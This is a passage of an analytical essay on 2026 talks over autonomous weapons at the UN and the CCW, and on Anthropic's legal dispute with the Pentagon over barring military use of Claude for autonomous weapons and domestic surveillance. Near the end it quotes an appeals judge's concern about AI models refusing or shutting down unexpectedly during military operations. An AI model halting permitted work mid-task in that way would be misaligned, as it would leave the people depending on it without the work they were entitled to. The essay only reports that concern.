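They also cut a good deal in the final days. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair removed a paragraph that Austria said had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the equivalent provision in the December version, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

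The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what had gone from it by then:

- references to designing and developing the weapons;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- all international law except humanitarian law.

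The report kept a definition, a statement that the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The test of who selects the target therefore survived almost intact, but the explicit requirement of predictability and the appeal to ethics were dropped. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for the cuts. Limiting the text to humanitarian law also matters for police robots, because human rights law governs most police shootings. Such a text would not cover a machine like the one San Francisco considered, even if it fired on its own.

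Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, accepted the report with conditions. Its delegate said that references to control do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### The votes in New York and Geneva

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 163 countries voted in favour and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In the week before the Geneva conference, North Korea boasted of a new torpedo system that uses AI.

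The resolution could not bind the CCW's members. When they met on 16 November, they had a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to launch negotiations on rules that would prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The Congressional Research Service had listed New Zealand among the opponents of a ban in 2020, so its support for the proposal marked a shift, though a two-tier treaty is milder than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

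Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them CCW members. By November the number was nearly 100, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). If almost all of these belong to the CCW, they make up more than three-quarters of its 128 members. The 163 states in the UN committee's majority were about 84% of the UN's 193 members. The majorities in the two bodies therefore seem similar, and the outcomes differed mainly because the CCW decides by consensus.

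The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. Russia's procedural objections also forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings during the week, The News International reports, and the delegates finished only after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Some delegates had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, but the Associated Press report carried by WFTV gives the word as "elaborate".

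The new mandate gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol among the options, A News reports. Because their task is to develop an instrument rather than negotiate one, a government can take part without conceding that a treaty should follow. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year.

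Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, and the members had indeed never before agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons. She also insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. But any member can still refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028, and the governments that refused in 2026 have given no sign of changing their minds.

### What the governments' positions rest on

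The seven countries behind the treaty proposal appeal to both morality and law. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. None of the seven is a leading developer of these weapons, so they would probably give up less under the boundary they want than the United States or Israel would.

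Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons could do less harm than others, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. This position is legally coherent, but it would let each government judge its own robots, which is plainly in Russia's interest.

The American position has a similar basis. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Washington and Moscow both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the Americans sought more flexibility over human judgement in particular. The United States has at least published a directive by which others can judge its conduct, and the directive's definition covers the Harpy. Israel has a direct interest, since an Israeli company makes the Harpy.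 But its stated argument, that what matters is who determines the target, is one of the better ones in the debate.

Britain bases its position on humanitarian law and has quietly moved away from its old definition. In September its delegates proposed wording based on what a weapon "can" do, which did not mention understanding intent. China also accepted the experts' report, so it no longer insists on its five features as the only basis for talks. It asked for a next mandate that all sides could accept, and gave no moral reason for drawing the line in any particular place.

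Guterres uses the strongest moral language of anyone involved, but he has asked for a narrower treaty than that language suggests. The UN disarmament office's page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes his 2023 recommendation to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight "and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. If a weapon must meet both conditions, the ban would not cover a machine that chose its human targets lawfully, however repugnant he finds it.

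### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic drew its boundary in a contract. It would not let the American armed forces use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States, and it kept that position through months of negotiation. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* explains that the government can apply this label to companies that expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage, and that no American company had publicly received it before under the statute in that case. Anthropic sued, and says the decision has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

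Anthropic gave different kinds of reason for its two restrictions. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which better technology would not change. It opposes autonomous weapons because, it says, AI models are not yet reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The company has not said that it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, and good enough test results would remove its stated reason for refusing. It also does not seem to object to military work in general, since Claude was reportedly used in the war in Iran.

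The Pentagon responds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Both sides have a reasonable principle. A company that thinks its technology is unsafe for a particular use ought to be able to restrict that use, but a military may want to decide for itself whether to take the risk in battle. The dispute is largely about who has the final say, since the Pentagon's own directive also requires testing and review before anyone fields an autonomous weapon.

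Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results on them. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. The government had argued that it acted because Anthropic refused its contractual terms, not because of the company's views.

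On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's restrictions and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering asking the full court to review the case.

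Katsas's worry is also about reliability. Anthropic fears that a model will attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon fears that it will stop working when soldiers depend on it. A commander would want to know the odds of both failures. Lin considered how the government may treat a critic, and the appeals court considered what the Pentagon may reasonably regard as a danger to its supplies. As reported, neither court decided whether armies should let machines choose their targets.

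### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, within hours of the breakdown with Anthropic. The wording it published at the time permits all lawful uses, but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each strike, this exclusion may forbid little that the Pentagon would otherwise have allowed. It also depends on how the Pentagon interprets the law, and could narrow if the Pentagon relaxed its directive. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted any lawful use as its standard.

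Anthropic's restriction also differs from the robot makers' pledge, which rules out any gun on a general-purpose robot. Anthropic's restriction allows a remote-controlled gun but not software that would replace its operator.

OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. That may restrict autonomous weapons more effectively than the wording about human control, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre.
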